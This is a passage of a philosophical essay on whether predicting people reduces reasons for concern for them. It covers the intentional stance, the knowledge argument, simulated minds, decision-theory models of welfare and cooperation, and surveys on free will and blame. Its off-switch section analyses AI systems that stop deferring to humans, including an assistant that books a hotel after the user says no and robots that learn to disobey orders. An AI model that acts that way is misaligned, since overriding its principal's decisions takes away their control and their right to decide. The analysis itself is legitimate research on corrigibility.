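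Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers on the telephone and vibrations of his vocal cords. But if he had dialled with his other hand or had a cold, the market would have reacted the same way. All these physically different events are orders for 500 shares. A Martian who doesn't see what these events have in common doesn't know which differences affect what happens next.

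Dennett illustrates this with a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. The human overhears a Mrs Gardner say on the telephone, in effect, that her husband is coming home early with his boss and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the path of every object involved, including a near collision five miles away. To him the human's success looks like magic. Dennett admits that the story is flawed, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating that human as having beliefs. He concludes that beings who theorise and communicate must take the intentional stance at least toward themselves, so the Martians must have the concept of belief even if they fail to apply it to us.

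If Dennett is right, the Martians would be mistaken to deny that the teacher believes and wants things. They could still answer that they don't care. He says the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them", but a real pattern isn't automatically a reason to protect anything. A person can see a real pattern in the prime numbers, for example, and not care about it. The Martians have a reason to help the teacher because pain is bad for her, which the stockbroker example doesn't establish.

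Still, the Martians' way of predicting would hinder concern. Suppose one of them wanted to help the teacher. He could use physics to predict how each possible intervention would rearrange her particles, but he wouldn't know which rearrangements amounted to her headache going away. He would have to recognise that she had a headache before he could be kind to her.

### Knowing a pain and feeling it

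Even a predictor that recognises that the teacher has a headache might lack something she knows from having it. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, imagines a woman, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about people, including how their brains respond to colour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argues that she learns what it is like to see red. If so, she didn't know everything before, and physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical, is false.

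Jackson stresses that Mary's important discovery is about other people. She had never seen red before, so she had missed no facts about her own experiences of it. But other people had been seeing red all along, and she now realises "how impoverished her conception" of their mental lives has been.

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability instead of a fact. She can now imagine and remember red, but she already knew everything there was to know about other people's experiences. Jackson answers by imagining that she remembers a lecture on whether we can know other minds and starts to worry that she is generalising wildly from her own case. He says she can't be worrying about her abilities, since those haven't changed, so she must be worrying about whether she has learned something about other people.

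Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he holds that "the redness of our reds" can be deduced in principle from enough information about the physical world. Other philosophers still defend the original argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*.

Mary might instead have seen colours but never felt pain, while knowing every physical fact about the teacher's headache. If Jackson's later view is right, she could work out what the headache is like without ever having one. If Lewis and Nemirow are right, she has all the facts but can't imagine the pain, which might make it less vivid to her and so perhaps less moving. If Jackson's earlier view is right, she is missing a fact, possibly the one that makes pain bad. Even then, she knows that the teacher is lying in a dark room and badly wants the headache to stop.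 That is enough to justify fetching an aspirin, just as doctors can be justified in treating kidney stones without having had one.

In *Omnisubjectivity*, Zagzebski argues that God's complete knowledge requires much more than this. An omniscient being must be able to distinguish Mary's experiences before and after she left the room, and must know how they differ. Zagzebski claims that the only way to distinguish such experiences is to have them, at least in imagination. So an omniscient being must grasp every conscious state from the point of view of the creature in it, a property she calls "omnisubjectivity".

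Zagzebski makes a similar argument about the word "I", using an example from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper trailing sugar through a supermarket from a torn bag might see a woman in a mirror making a mess and not realise that she is looking at herself. When she realises it, she stops, picks up the bag and perhaps blushes. An omniscient being has to know how her state of mind has changed, and Zagzebski thinks it can know this only by taking up the shopper's perspective.

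Zagzebski models omnisubjectivity on empathy. When a woman empathises with a grieving friend, she takes on the friend's perspective and comes to feel something like the friend's grief, while remaining aware that her feeling is a copy. An omnisubjective being would do this perfectly and for every kind of conscious state. Zagzebski suggests that a copy of an emotion is itself an emotion, so anyone who copies the friend's grief grieves, but that a copy of a choice isn't a choice, and someone who copies a judgment may disagree with it.

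If Zagzebski is right, an omnisubjective predictor would feel the teacher's headache at full strength. That would not guarantee concern, because she allows that one person can empathise with another purely to understand them, without affection or even sympathy. Her example is empathising with the person who carried out a suicide attack as well as with the victims. A predictor that perfectly copied everybody would feel a bully's enjoyment as exactly as his victim's fear, so it would need something besides empathy to take the victim's side. It would still know very well what it was choosing between, and Zagzebski thinks such a being would understand much more deeply what is good for each person.

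In later work, Zagzebski goes further and concludes that God is a "co-subject" of every conscious state she has. For a being like that, the teacher's headache would be its own pain too, so it would have a selfish reason to relieve it. That is different from wanting the teacher to be well for her own sake.

Zagzebski's argument doesn't apply directly to the machine, because predicting someone takes less than omniscience. The machine has to foresee that the teacher will cancel her lessons and describe the pain as a tight band around her head, and it could do this extremely accurately without knowing how the pain feels. Physicalists can also reply that one can tell experiences apart without having them, just as a chemist can distinguish two wines without tasting either. Zagzebski assumes that physicalism is false, so her argument shows at most that knowing a pain fully may require something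 like feeling it if the physical facts leave something out.

### Models that might be moral patients

Zagzebski's predictor copies the teacher's grief and so grieves too. A machine might instead contain a model of the teacher that grieves while the machine itself feels nothing. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations.

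*Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI safety concepts, describes how making a model of a person more accurate could make it conscious. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its approximate shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers has to calculate how air flows over the wings, and as its predictions improve, the calculation looks more like a detailed simulation of flight. Similarly, the most accurate model of a person may have to work somewhat like that person's mind. If the resemblance is close enough, the model may be conscious while it runs. It wouldn't have to be the same person, or even human, to be a moral patient.

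To predict how the teacher will react when her brother asks for money, the machine might run thousands of versions of her, each a moral patient and many of them upset, and delete each one after getting the answer.

Whether this could happen depends mainly on whether a computer program can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think it can, because they hold that the right computations would produce experience in silicon as well as in neurons. Schwitzgebel and Mara offer a related argument about moral status. If a surgeon replaced a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributed exactly the same to her psychology, she would keep her rights. She should still have them if the surgeon continued until nothing biological was left. The argument assumes that artificial parts could preserve consciousness, which sceptics deny. A sceptic can say that simulating a headache doesn't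 cause pain, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how people react to torture, so it builds simulated humans with fully functioning simulated brains and tortures them. He thinks the natural reaction is that this would be horrific if the simulated people are conscious and perhaps acceptable if they aren't. The agency can't find out whether they are conscious by checking its forecasts, because the forecasts could be right either way.

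Accurate prediction may not require such detailed models. The human who overheard Mrs Gardner predicted the car, the boss and the wine without simulating anybody's brain. The intentional stance takes little computation because it leaves out nearly all the detail, and a machine could probably predict many of the teacher's decisions in the same way. The danger grows when the machine tries to predict her exact words, or her behaviour in a situation unlike any she has been in.

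To keep models safely below the threshold, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns either "not a person" or "don't know" for any program. It may return "don't know" for many programs that aren't conscious, but it must never return "not a person" for one that is. A test that clears only an empty program is easy to build. Arbital explains that a useful test would be hard to build because it would have to clear models good enough to predict humans, while philosophers disagree about which programs are conscious.

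Bostrom and Shulman also mention a digital actor that plays a suffering character. This is harmless if the actor only pretends. But a digital "method actor" might produce an internal model of the character that really suffers. Unlike Zagzebski's God, the actor could then contain a great deal of pain without feeling any of it.

These models also provide an extreme test of whether predictability reduces moral status. Suppose the machine runs a conscious model of the teacher through a miserable afternoon, records every step, and then runs exactly the same program again. The machine can now predict with certainty everything the model will think and feel. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs contain twice as much experience as one. If they are right, the second afternoon is as bad as the first, even though it is fully predictable. The objection that an exact repetition adds no new suffering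 is about whether duplicates count separately, and it would apply equally if nobody had recorded the first run.

### Reasons that a predictor can overlook

To tell whether prediction has removed a reason for concern or only hidden it, we can ask what would happen if the predictor learned more. If the Martian came to understand that the teacher's head hurts, he would discover an existing reason to help her. The same is true of a machine that found out its models were conscious. On the contractarian view that ties morality to bargaining power, learning more about the teacher's pain would make no difference, because she would still have nothing to bargain with. Setting that view aside, I think predictability leaves the reasons for concern in place and at most lets a predictor overlook them.

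People often learn what others feel by guessing wrong. A husband who assumes his wife is happy to move to another city learns otherwise when she bursts into tears, and then he has to think about what the move means to her. A machine that predicts her tears from her pulse and search history is never surprised by them. If its model of her leaves out her feelings, no failed forecast will prompt it to correct the omission.

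## Decision theory: what better prediction changes in a choice that affects someone

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by what it believes each action would lead to and by how much it values the results. Predictive power belongs with the beliefs and moral concern with the values, and a small model can keep them apart. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected value of:

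its own gain + w × the other person's welfare

An agent with welfare weight w = 0 is indifferent to the person affected, and one with w = 1 counts her good equally with its own. An agent that becomes better at prediction estimates both her welfare and its own gain more accurately, but its w stays the same.

### A seller who knows whom the product will suit

A shop sells a sleep remedy and gains 5 on every sale. The remedy benefits half of the customers by 10 and harms the other half by 10. Every customer will buy it if the shop offers it. The shop predicts whether the remedy will help or harm each customer, and is right with probability p.

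If the seller offers the remedy only to people it expects to benefit, each sale is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, to the customer on average. That comes to 2 at 60% accuracy and 9 at 95%.

A seller with w = 1 won't always follow this rule. Selling to someone it expects the remedy to harm still brings in 5, and harms that customer by 20p − 10 on average. At 60% accuracy the expected harm is only 2, so the seller offers the remedy to everyone, and customers gain nothing on average. Above 75% accuracy, the expected harm exceeds the 5 it earns from the sale, so it turns these customers away. At 95%, for example, the expected harm is 9, and the seller turns away half of all customers even though this halves its income. Better prediction therefore makes this seller treat its customers much better without changing how much it cares about them.

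With a smaller w, better prediction may make no difference. The seller turns someone away only if w(20p − 10) is greater than 5, which requires a w above 0.5 even for a perfect predictor. A seller with w = 0.4 who knows for certain that the remedy will harm a customer still sells it to him, as an indifferent seller would.

If only some people will buy, a seller with w = 0 uses its predictive skill to find them. It has no use for knowing whom the remedy suits. Suppose it can approach ten people a day, and one in five would buy. It makes about two sales a day by approaching people at random, and ten with perfect prediction. The effect on customers depends on why they buy. If they have tried a sample and know that the remedy works for them, the seller does them a lot of good without meaning to. If they buy because they are exhausted and believe the packaging, the seller may mostly harm them.

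*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models an online platform that offers products to a user who only slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and AI lets the platform learn which ones. In the model, this benefits users if the gloss wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts, and the platform's concern for users is not a factor. A platform with more products to choose from can manipulate users more, because it can offer more products that are glossy but bad.

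### Restraint without concern

An agent with w = 0 can still have reasons to treat people well. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player who takes the other's choice as fixed does better by defecting, whatever that choice is.

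Suppose an indifferent machine plays this game with the schoolteacher and can predict her perfectly. If she will cooperate no matter what, the machine exploits her by defecting and gets 5 instead of 3. If she will cooperate only if it does, the machine cooperates and gets 3 instead of 1. Her predictability protects her in the second case, because the machine cooperates only if it foresees that she would defect in response to its defection.

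The machine would spare those people out of concern only if w were above 2/3, since 3 + 3w has to be more than 5. It would need less concern to cooperate with someone who is certain to defect. Cooperating with a defector is worth 5w to the machine and defecting is worth 1 + w, so any w above 1/4 is enough. A machine with w = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. This happens because the model counts welfare but has no term for fairness, and with these payoffs the machine gives up 1 to give a defector 4, but gives up 2 to give a cooperator only 3.

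The teacher can make her cooperation depend on the machine's only if she can tell what it is going to do. But prediction in one direction isn't enough for cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example from Hume in which two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second correctly predicts that his neighbour, once helped, will have no reason to return the favour. Because of this, he doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

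The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people in this position would do better to become "constrained maximisers". Roughly, a constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, even when he could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. If the neighbour were visibly like this, the other farmer would help him today, foreseeing that he would return the help tomorrow. *Two Gauthiers?*, by MacIntosh, summarises the argument as saying that it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with similar people, and that it is rational to act on it once one has it.

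Even if the disposition is worth acquiring, it may not be rational to act on it. Once his own corn is in, the neighbour would be better off staying at home. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids this problem by treating players as computer programs that can read one another. A program that cooperates under certain conditions does so whenever they hold, and has no later chance to reconsider.

Gauthier's argument also requires that others can see what kind of agent one is. He called an agent transparent if its intentions are completely visible, and thought humans were at least "translucent". The payoffs above determine how translucent they would have to be. Suppose a newcomer joins a group of constrained maximisers who always recognise one another. If he is one of them, he gets 3 from each encounter. If he is only pretending, he gets 1 when they see through him and 5 when they don't. If they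 see through him with probability q, he averages 5 − 4q, which is less than 3 only if q is more than one half.

This calculation assumes that everyone else in the group has a fixed disposition. Franssen (1994) criticises Gauthier on this point in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, arguing that the case for constrained maximisation can be read as covering only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, not a population of rational actors all making the same choice.

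A machine that predicts people much better than they predict it could work out exactly what would make it look trustworthy, and so keep q low. Gauthier's argument therefore gives it a reason for restraint only if people can also find out what it would do. They may be able to if they have its source code and can run a copy. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analysed games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to simulate the other. If the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first player doesn't trust the second, simulation allows outcomes that are better for both. In some other games, however, it leaves both worse off.

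Even when each agent can fully see the other's strategy, unconditional cooperators can still be exploited. Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate with them, but Danielson proposed a different strategy, reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only with those who would otherwise defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, programs that approximate this strategy do as well as constrained maximisers against several familiar opponents and better against unconditional cooperators, where they score 5 instead of 3. A purely selfish designer would have reason to prefer Danielson's strategy.

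### When a well-meaning machine stops asking

A good predictor might ignore what someone has to say even if it cares about them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for a particular human, but which is uncertain what that is. In the model above, this robot has no gain of its own and a positive w.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. In the teacher's case, the robot is her machine and the action is accepting the nearer job on her behalf. If the machine acts at once, the expected result is E[U], the average of U over everything it thinks possible. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. It can also propose the action and let her decide. If she approves it exactly when U is positive, the result is max(U, 0), which is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

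Without asking, the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. The value of asking is therefore:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of asking is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. When E[U] is positive, the machine would accept the job without asking, so asking helps only if she would have refused it. The value of asking is then the probability that the job is bad for her, multiplied by how bad it would be on average in those cases.

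If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this works out as s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s) for a positive m. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With a mean of 1, the results are:

| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action is bad for her | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
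| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |

In each row, the machine expects the same benefit to her and cares about her equally. But halving its uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 makes asking her about twenty times less valuable. If interrupting her during a lesson reduces her benefit by 0.05, the machine will ask in the first two rows but not in the third.

This calculation assumes that she judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also model an adult who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that, if asking her doesn't reduce the action's value, the machine should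 defer to her only when the size of m is at most s²/(2β).

If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the machine should defer even to someone with up to a 38% chance of approving an action that does 1 unit of harm. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 12%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 1 in 3,000, and hardly anyone is that reliable.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob could ask her first, but her answer is unreliable because she might lie, deceive herself or be misheard. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking raises this to 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, Rob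 does better to book without asking.

Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but not to defer to her. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and she says no. Rob should be about 84% sure that she doesn't want the hotel, but it books the room anyway, because she gains 45 on average if she would like the hotel and loses only 5 if she wouldn't.

Disobedience of this kind can benefit the human. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that learns what a human wants from her orders, some of which are mistaken. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only her best orders, and it served her better than a robot that always obeyed. This depended on the robot having a good model of her. A robot whose model left out some of the things she cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

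The value of asking people what they want depends on the machine's confidence, which may not match its accuracy. An overconfident machine that predicts badly will stop asking just as readily as one that predicts well. So a machine's failure to ask is weak evidence that it knows what people want, and even weaker evidence that it doesn't care.

An AI can also have reasons not to ask even if the human never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI can run some code that deletes files. Only the human knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code was written for. If the AI always asks, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new system, which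 could crash an old computer. Asking about the old-system code lowers the payoff because the human would sometimes refuse code that she would have approved if she had known what the AI knows.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if an AI observes everything the human observes, it never needs to defer to her. Knowing what she wants isn't enough. The AI may be certain that the teacher wants a friendly school near her mother, but not know that the headmaster of the nearby school once lied to her. If it could predict both what she wants and everything she knows that bears on the choice, it would gain nothing by asking her, however much it cared about her.

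### What the model leaves out

The off-switch robot asks the human only to find out what is good for her. If it also respected her right to decide, it would ask even when the answer was worth only 0.004 to her.

The model also assumes that the machine can estimate welfare, although much of the machine's evidence will be about what people choose. The machine might predict perfectly that a man will buy the sleep remedy but be wrong about whether he will be glad he did. And the model has only one agent. Agrawal and colleagues show that machines that would each defer to a human on their own can stop deferring when the effects of their actions interact.

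The model takes w as given and does not link it to predictive accuracy. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. But w and accuracy may not be independent in an actual mind. A machine with w = 1 would have no reason to lower its w deliberately, since by its present values that would be bad for people. Its w might still change without its choosing this, as an exhausted nurse's concern for her patients can.

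An indifferent machine might have a selfish reason to raise its w if people could inspect its motives and would cooperate only with an agent that cared about them. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, its w would have to exceed 2/3 for the most trusting people to deal with it safely. But it would then also cooperate with known cheats, so Gauthier's disposition would serve its interests better than real concern.

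## Surveys: how people judge someone whose choices are perfectly predicted

Philosophers on both sides of the free will debate say that ordinary people agree with them. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, tested this by giving undergraduates who hadn't studied free will a story in which scientists have discovered all the laws of nature and built a supercomputer that predicts everything with 100% accuracy. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, the computer calculates that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does.

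Most of the students said this was impossible. The researchers asked them to imagine it anyway, and 76% then judged that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In a separate group, 83% judged him blameworthy. To check whether disapproval of the robbery was driving these answers, the team told other groups that Jeremy saved a child from a burning building or went jogging:

| What Jeremy did | Acted of his own free will | Deserved blame or praise | Could have chosen not to |
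|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Saved a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Went jogging | 79% | not asked | 43% |

The three columns come from different students, so no one was adjusting one answer to match another. Most thought Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only a minority thought he could have chosen to leave the child. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may require the ability to do otherwise before blaming someone, but not before praising him.

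The students may have focused on the prediction and ignored the laws of nature behind it. If so, the survey is a weaker test of attitudes to determinism, but it still shows that most of them saw no conflict between being predictable and being free.

The team wrote a second story to emphasise causes instead. It is about identical twins whose genes and upbringing completely cause their beliefs and values. A selfish family adopts Fred and a kind one adopts Barney. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000, which Fred keeps and Barney returns. Again, 76% said that both acted freely. Only 60% blamed Fred, compared with the 83% who blamed Jeremy, though keeping a wallet is also a lesser offence than robbing a bank.

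### Reading Jill's brain and changing it

Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, used a story in which a woman called Jill wears a lightweight brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making them. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. On election day they see that she is about to vote for Green for governor, and she does.

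Nahmias and Thompson report in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that 91% of 122 students agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if this technology existed. Since 80% thought the technology was possible, these students were also less inclined to dismiss the story than the participants who judged Jeremy.

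Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists can also alter Jill's brain activity, changing her decision without her noticing. When the neuroscientists changed her vote, 80% said she lacked free will and 74% said she wasn't responsible. Nahmias and Thompson think people deny that someone is free when they believe something has bypassed her reasons. In this version, 59% said Jill's reasons played no role in the altered vote, compared with 21% who said her reasons had no effect in the version with prediction alone. Most readers of the prediction version apparently assumed that Jill voted for Green because she preferred Green, and that the scanner was detecting this preference.

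The manipulation story also included a vote that the neuroscientists left alone. Only 74% of participants said Jill cast it freely, compared with 91% in the version where the scientists had no power to interfere. A machine that predicts the schoolteacher extremely well will often be able to steer her too, so people might see her as less free even when the machine doesn't interfere.

How the choices are predicted seems to matter less. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found similar patterns when they stressed that the mind is physical and when they suggested that it isn't, using a story with mindreaders instead of neuroscientists.

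### Whether respondents accept the prediction

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that many people called Jill free because they hadn't taken in the story. They gave the original texts to Americans online and analysed 102 responses. The basic result held up, as 94% said the predicted Jill chose freely and nobody said so of the manipulated Jill.

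Rose and colleagues then looked at how the people who called the predicted Jill free had answered three other questions. Of this group, 69% said she could still have voted for someone else after the brain activity that led to her vote. Asked about the point when she became aware of what she was going to do, 81% said she could still have voted differently and 84% said she could have changed her mind. Rose and colleagues count each of these answers as a misreading, because in the story the brain activity comes first and the prediction is never wrong. By this standard, 60% misread the story on all three questions, although the text stayed on the screen while they answered. The researchers call this "intrusion", meaning that people's assumption that human choices are open until the last moment changes how they understand the story.

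If that is right, many of the 94% were judging a woman whom scientists had predicted correctly but who might have surprised them, not someone perfectly predictable. People ordinarily think of their friends this way. Going by the percentages, only about three in ten readers of the prediction story both called Jill free and denied that she could have voted differently after the brain activity. So the high figures for Jeremy and Jill don't show that people accept perfect prediction and still see the person as free.

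But a respondent who says that Jill could have voted differently may still have understood the scenario. She may mean that Jill could have voted for someone else if she had wanted to, in which case the scanner would have shown something different. In the same sense, the teacher could have lent her brother money that she had but chose to keep.

Rose and colleagues tried to rule out this reading with a simpler story, in which scientists predict that Jill will push a button with her left hand. Participants rated their agreement that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the right hand. Average agreement was 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.1 when scientists had manipulated her. In another experiment, participants imagined the universe recreated exactly as it was just before Jill decided. When asked how likely she was to use her right hand this time, 69% gave a figure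 other than 0% or 100%. Some may just have been unsure what would happen, but that uncertainty doesn't easily explain the answers about identical brain activity.

Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, returned to Jeremy's case with 1,296 participants. Some read about the supercomputer, and others about a universe that keeps restarting and unfolds identically each time. The researchers asked for the chance that Jeremy would do something other than what he was bound to do according to the story. Among participants who read about a human and put this chance at zero, only 39% called him free.

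That figure could be lower than it would be if everyone accepted the prediction. The researchers argue that seeing someone as free leads people to think he might act differently. If so, excluding everyone who gave Jeremy some chance of acting differently excludes many people who were already inclined to call him free. However, *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that when researchers drew participants' attention to the two meanings of "could have done otherwise", most answers supported the view that determinism rules out free will and responsibility.

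In some of the 2020 versions, a robot robbed the bank or saved the child. Participants rated the robot as much less free than Jeremy, even though the supercomputer predicted both perfectly.

I think the misreadings matter more for the debate about determinism than for the question about the machine. The machine is nearly always right about the teacher, but she might occasionally do something it didn't predict. People who think there is a small chance Jill will do something else have misread her story, but they may be imagining a case much like the teacher's, and most of them call such a person free.

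### Seeing other people as more predictable

People may find it easier to believe that someone else's life is predictable than that their own is. *People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) reports four experiments on this, also described in *Everyone thinks everyone else has less free will* (Choi, 2010). In the first, fifty college students rated the predictability of decisions such as a choice of major or career, and rated their own lives about one point less predictable than their roommates' on a seven-point scale. In two more experiments, restaurant workers and students generally thought that they had more possible futures than their peers. These included more bad futures, which makes simple self-flattery a less likely explanation.

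In the fourth study, 58 students built models to predict what they and a roommate would do on a Saturday night or after college. They gave most weight to intentions and desires when predicting their own behavior, but to personality when predicting the roommate's. For example, a student might think that she will stay in on Saturday because she wants to finish an essay, but that her roommate will stay in because the roommate is shy.

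Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the first experiment three times. They measured the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others as an effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. In the third replication, they also had one group rate both themselves and someone else.

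| Participants | Number | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 50 | 1.08 |
| Hong Kong undergraduates | 47 | 0.84 |
| US students online | 126 | 0.30 |
| Larger online student sample, rating themselves or another person | 424 | 0.33 |
| Larger online student sample, rating both | 434 | 0.00 |

The effect therefore seems to be real but much smaller than in the original study. In the larger sample, it was about a third of a point on the seven-point scale and was clear only for future events. The result for the 126 US students was too uncertain to count as support by itself.

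The gap disappeared when people rated both themselves and someone else. Chandrashekar and colleagues think participants may have noticed the inconsistency and corrected it, though they didn't test this directly. If so, people don't firmly believe that others are more predictable than themselves.

These ratings also may not measure beliefs about free will. A student who calls her own career unpredictable may mean only that she doesn't know what she'll end up doing. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that the usual questionnaires on free will don't directly mention unpredictability. Pronin and Kugler's experiments, as Choi describes them, also didn't measure whether the students cared less about roommates they found predictable.

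### Asking about concern instead of blame

After reading the stories about Jeremy and Jill, participants answered questions about freedom, choice and responsibility. Nadelhoffer and colleagues also asked how much reward or punishment Jeremy deserved. None of these surveys asked how bad it would be if a guard shot Jeremy during the robbery, or how much trouble someone should take to spare Jill a migraine. Answers about freedom or blame are a poor substitute. Someone who thinks Jill's vote wasn't free can still believe that her migraine hurts, and in the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, judgments about punishment didn't always match judgments about harm.

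In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) had 1,163 people read descriptions of AIs that varied on 11 features and judge how morally wrong it would be to harm them. All 11 features made harm seem worse, and a human-like body and prosociality had some of the largest effects. The participants judged AIs, not people whose choices someone can predict.

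In one of two online experiments, Riley (2021) varied what people believed about the free will of sea turtles harmed by plastic pollution, to test whether beliefs about an animal's agency reduce moral concern for it. A researcher could adapt this design by telling one group that scientists predict all of Jill's choices, telling another group nothing about prediction, and asking both how wrong it would be to hurt her. Comparing their answers would show whether learning that someone is predictable changes concern for her, separately from blame.

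Even in that survey, respondents would be reading about the predictions rather than making them. A scientist who had watched the woman's decisions appear on a screen for a month might feel differently about her than someone who had read about it for three minutes. Pronin and Kugler's students came a little closer to the scientist's position when they built models of their roommates' Saturday nights, but they already knew their roommates and lived with them.

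## Experiments: explaining people by causes, and the effect on blame and empathy

The neuroscientists in Jill's story could foresee her vote, but the people who judged her learned nothing about why she preferred Green. In many other experiments, psychologists tell participants about a cause of someone's behaviour, such as a gene or an unhappy childhood, and measure how they feel about that person. The participants don't become much better at predicting anyone, so these experiments can only test how seeing the causes of behaviour affects people. But some of them measure concern directly, which the surveys about Jeremy and Jill did not.

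### Judges and a psychopath's genes

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 US state trial judges a hypothetical case, adapted from a real one, in which a man had committed aggravated battery. Every judge read a psychiatrist's testimony that the man was a psychopath. Some also read that his psychopathy was related to a low-activity version of MAOA, a gene that affects how the body breaks down dopamine and serotonin. The defence presented the testimony in some versions of the case, and the prosecution did in the others.

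The genetic evidence modestly reduced the average sentence, from 13.9 years to 12.8, and raised the share of judges who listed mitigating factors from 29.7% to 47.8%. A reanalysis of the data found no effect on the female judges. The title refers to the worry that such evidence can also hurt a defendant. If a man's genes make him violent, he may seem less to blame for what he did but more likely to do it again.

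*Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Guillen Gonzalez, Bittlinger and colleagues, 2019) describes a repeat of the experiment with German judges. The genetic evidence made the judges consider the man less legally responsible but didn't change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the evidence, 23% of judges committed him to a psychiatric hospital against his will, compared with 6% otherwise. Committing him this way resembles the quarantine Pereboom proposes for dangerous people.

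Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues also report criticisms of the American study. The judges had read that treatment doesn't work on adult psychopaths, which may have led them to consider future danger, and no group judged the same crime without the diagnosis. In their own study, 317 German law students read about a manslaughter by a psychopath. Students who didn't read the neurobiological explanation gave higher ratings of legal responsibility, but the explanations made no significant difference to the sentence or the type of custody.

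Experiments with mock jurors have also had mixed results. *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* lists several that found no effect, including four whose pooled results showed no change in guilty verdicts. Thomaidou and Berryessa (2024) interviewed 34 judges in 16 US states for *Bio-behavioral scientific evidence alters judges' sentencing decision-making*. The judges gave lighter sentences in cases with psychiatric evidence and treated brain disorders as more mitigating than trauma.

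### Neuroscience and the wish to punish

Determinism implies that everyone's behaviour has causes, not just that of a psychopath with an unusual gene. In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested whether a mechanistic view of people in general reduces support for retribution, which is punishment given because someone is thought to deserve it, whether or not it does any good.

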